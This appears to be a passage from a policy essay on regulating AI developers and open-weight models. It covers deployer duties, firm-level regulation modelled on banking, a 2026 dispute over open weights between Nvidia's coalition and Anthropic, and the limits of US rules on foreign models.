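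The more important assumption for misuse is that customers pay for safety. A hospital will pay more for software that gives fewer wrong answers, but a fraudster will not pay more for a model that protects his victims. If nobody pays for a kind of safety, firms may provide almost none of it without a rule, so there is little for even a weak rule to reduce. The result applies better to faulty products than to crime. In the economic model, the developer also has no liability of its own, and the specialist can always make up for what the developer left undone. Real deployers often cannot, since they have no access to the training data, and they might cancel a product instead of selling a slightly less safe one.

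Within those limits, the economic model undermines the claim that duties on deployers leave AI models alone, because the developer responds to the duty by building a different AI model. Developers in the economic model also have a financial reason to prefer such duties. This fits Microsoft's and OpenAI's advice to European officials to regulate applications, although both could have had other reasons. In the example, the arrangement that makes both firms better off also requires a minimum for the developer, which is model-based regulation.

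### Regulating developers as firms

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers without making the law depend on any one model. For example, they suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI. The figure could change, or the law could count only spending on computing power.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that AI developers are more like banks than drug makers because many dangers come from how a company operates. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so officials can assess each drug separately. They supervise the bank itself because its products can become risky overnight if its management fails. At an AI company, a spy could steal a training method, an employee could sabotage safety systems, or the company could use a powerful model internally without ever releasing it. A rule that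 applies only when a model goes on sale would miss all three.

Regulating firms also avoids some awkward definitions. A law based on training compute has to specify whether to count failed training runs, or the computing power used to generate artificial training data. A law that requires a report for every new model has to define "new", which is hard because developers constantly adjust and combine old models. A firm could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it finds in its models. Companies might try to stay below the spending threshold by dividing the work among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already deal with this in banking and labour law.

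The proposal is narrower than a law like HB 1709 because its spending threshold limits it to a handful of companies instead of everyone who uses AI. How much it would restrict those companies depends on the duties it imposes. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of possible duties, from publishing information about safety tests to the constant inspections and operating licences of nuclear power plants, and do not choose among them. A disclosure duty would rarely stop a release, while a licensing requirement could stop any release.

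The proposal's effect is also more explicit. A liability rule or a duty on deployers can change a developer's decisions even if no legislator voted for that result. Legislators would have to debate a law that let officials stop the largest developers from publishing weights, and a company could challenge the use of that power in court.

The main gap in regulating the largest firms concerns models behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that this approach would not be enough if much cheaper models could help someone make a biological weapon, and that they have no very good answer. They mention strict limits on possessing such models, but worry about personal liberty and doubt that the limits would work without international cooperation. They are more confident about strengthening hospitals, power grids and other critical infrastructure against attack.

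### The open-weight dispute of summer 2026

In July 2026 Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, unsettled the American market by coming close to the best American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could sanction foreign laboratories that stole from American ones through distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. SiliconANGLE reported that a year earlier the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, which places trade restrictions on foreign organisations. The listing would in effect have banned American companies from using those laboratories' models without a licence.

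The chip maker Nvidia and 24 other organisations responded on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights let startups and universities use advanced AI without training it, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and allow many researchers to find and fix flaws. They wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and no premature restrictions on open models. This is close to conduct-based regulation, since the law would respond to harm after it happened.

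The signatories had commercial reasons too. Companies that run their own models need chips, which Nvidia sells. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, although Meta had begun selling access to the closed Muse Spark 1.1 two weeks earlier. OpenAI and Google signed within days, but Anthropic, which had never released an open-weight model, did not.

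In a statement on Anthropic's website, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted to keep advanced chips out of China, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

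Mike Masnick, founder of the technology site Techdirt, wrote in the headline of *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) that the company "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". The software developer Iaso also accused Anthropic of advocating what amounts to a ban in *Anthropic posted cringe on main* (2026).

The charge is partly right about chips and distillation. Amodei himself wrote that distillation lets China build much better models than its chips would ordinarily allow, so a successful crackdown on distillation would make Chinese open models worse. But it would not forbid anyone from publishing weights, and developers elsewhere could still train and release their own models.

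The effect of mandatory testing depends on what the testers measure and what happens after a failure. If they test a model as its developer ships it, safeguards included, an open model can pass as easily as a hosted one, and the result is a poor guide to what people will do with the model. MacCarthy reports that people can sometimes strip an open model's safeguards in minutes, and that a Chinese model without safeguards answered a request for help making poliovirus to start a pandemic. If the testers remove the safeguards first, a dangerous open model fails, while the same model behind a company's filters may pass. For dangerous models, that test combined with a power to block release would amount to a ban on publishing the weights.

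It would still not ban all open-weight models, because less capable ones would be exempt. Amodei also pointed to research on modular training, which might make open models safer, and wanted tests to determine whether it works. He later told Fortune (2026) that he wanted rules to allow open-weight models while addressing their particular risks. "Conditional ban" is a fairer description than Masnick's, though the condition would affect more open models as they became more capable.

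Anthropic would gain from such a rule. David Sacks has warned that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). But the argument that a release cannot be undone does not depend on who makes it, and the signatories of Nvidia's letter accepted its premise when they wrote that released weights are beyond the developer's control. Rules that respond to harm assume that someone can correct the mistake. If criminals find a new use for a hosted model, the developer can block that use after the first victims complain. If the weights are public, a court can punish the criminals and the developer, but everyone who has a copy can still use the model. A developer that waits can still publish the weights later.

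Waiting also leaves startups and researchers without the model, and it prevents little harm if similar weights are already available. The letter's signatories argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. That is plausible for software, where a defender can use a model to find a flaw and repair it quickly. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (Axios, 2026) reported that Amodei rejected the claim that open models necessarily favour defenders. His best example was biology, where a model might help someone make a virus quickly but vaccinating a population takes years. The case for limits before release is therefore much stronger for biological weapons than for most cybercrime.

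### When the models come from abroad

American rules have little direct power over a developer in Beijing. In the week the United States restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Moonshot published Kimi K2.7-Code under a permissive licence, and another Chinese company, Z.ai, published the weights of GLM-5.2 days later. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* acknowledged that these releases did not prove the Chinese models equalled Mythos, but argued that export controls work only on something that "lives in one place" and can therefore only gain time.

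Liability for American developers has a similar limit. If it leads them to withhold a model, lawful customers and criminals can both turn to a foreign one. Withholding then prevents misuse mainly while the American model is ahead, a lead that Amodei put at a few months when Chinese developers use distillation. Foreign models may also reduce the pressure liability puts on American developers to withhold theirs, because negligence is harder to prove if the criminal could have downloaded an equally capable Chinese model.

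Hosts and cloud companies are easier for regulators to reach. MacCarthy would require safety reviews for open and closed models alike and ban those that fail. He argues that most people would need a site such as Hugging Face to get the weights, or servers from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run them, and that American law applies to these services. He quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who objects that published weights spread worldwide within minutes, so a ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. MacCarthy answers that governments ban guns and child abuse images even though some criminals still get them.

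The gun comparison is imperfect because a file can be copied for almost nothing, and users reuploaded thousands of models that the site Civitai had banned. MacCarthy's argument works better for the largest models, which need expensive hardware, than for small ones that run on an ordinary computer. He agrees that the law cannot easily reach foreign servers and wants cooperation with China on specific dangers such as biological weapons. Amodei also thinks testing would have to be global to be effective.

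*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the United States had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation. The US government was relying on narrower measures, such as limits on government purchases, while American companies made their own models harder to distil. The government's voluntary safety reviews apparently did not cover open models.

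Conduct rules apply to Americans who use foreign models. Fraud is illegal whether someone commits it with Kimi or ChatGPT, and a bank that uses either must obey the same lending laws. But a company that builds a medical assistant on a Chinese model may be the only business an injured patient can realistically sue, much as Vitek's patients sued DuPont after Vitek went bankrupt. The company's lawyers or insurers might insist on an American model whose developer could share the cost of a lawsuit. Many companies could then be unable to use foreign open models in practice, even though no law banned them.
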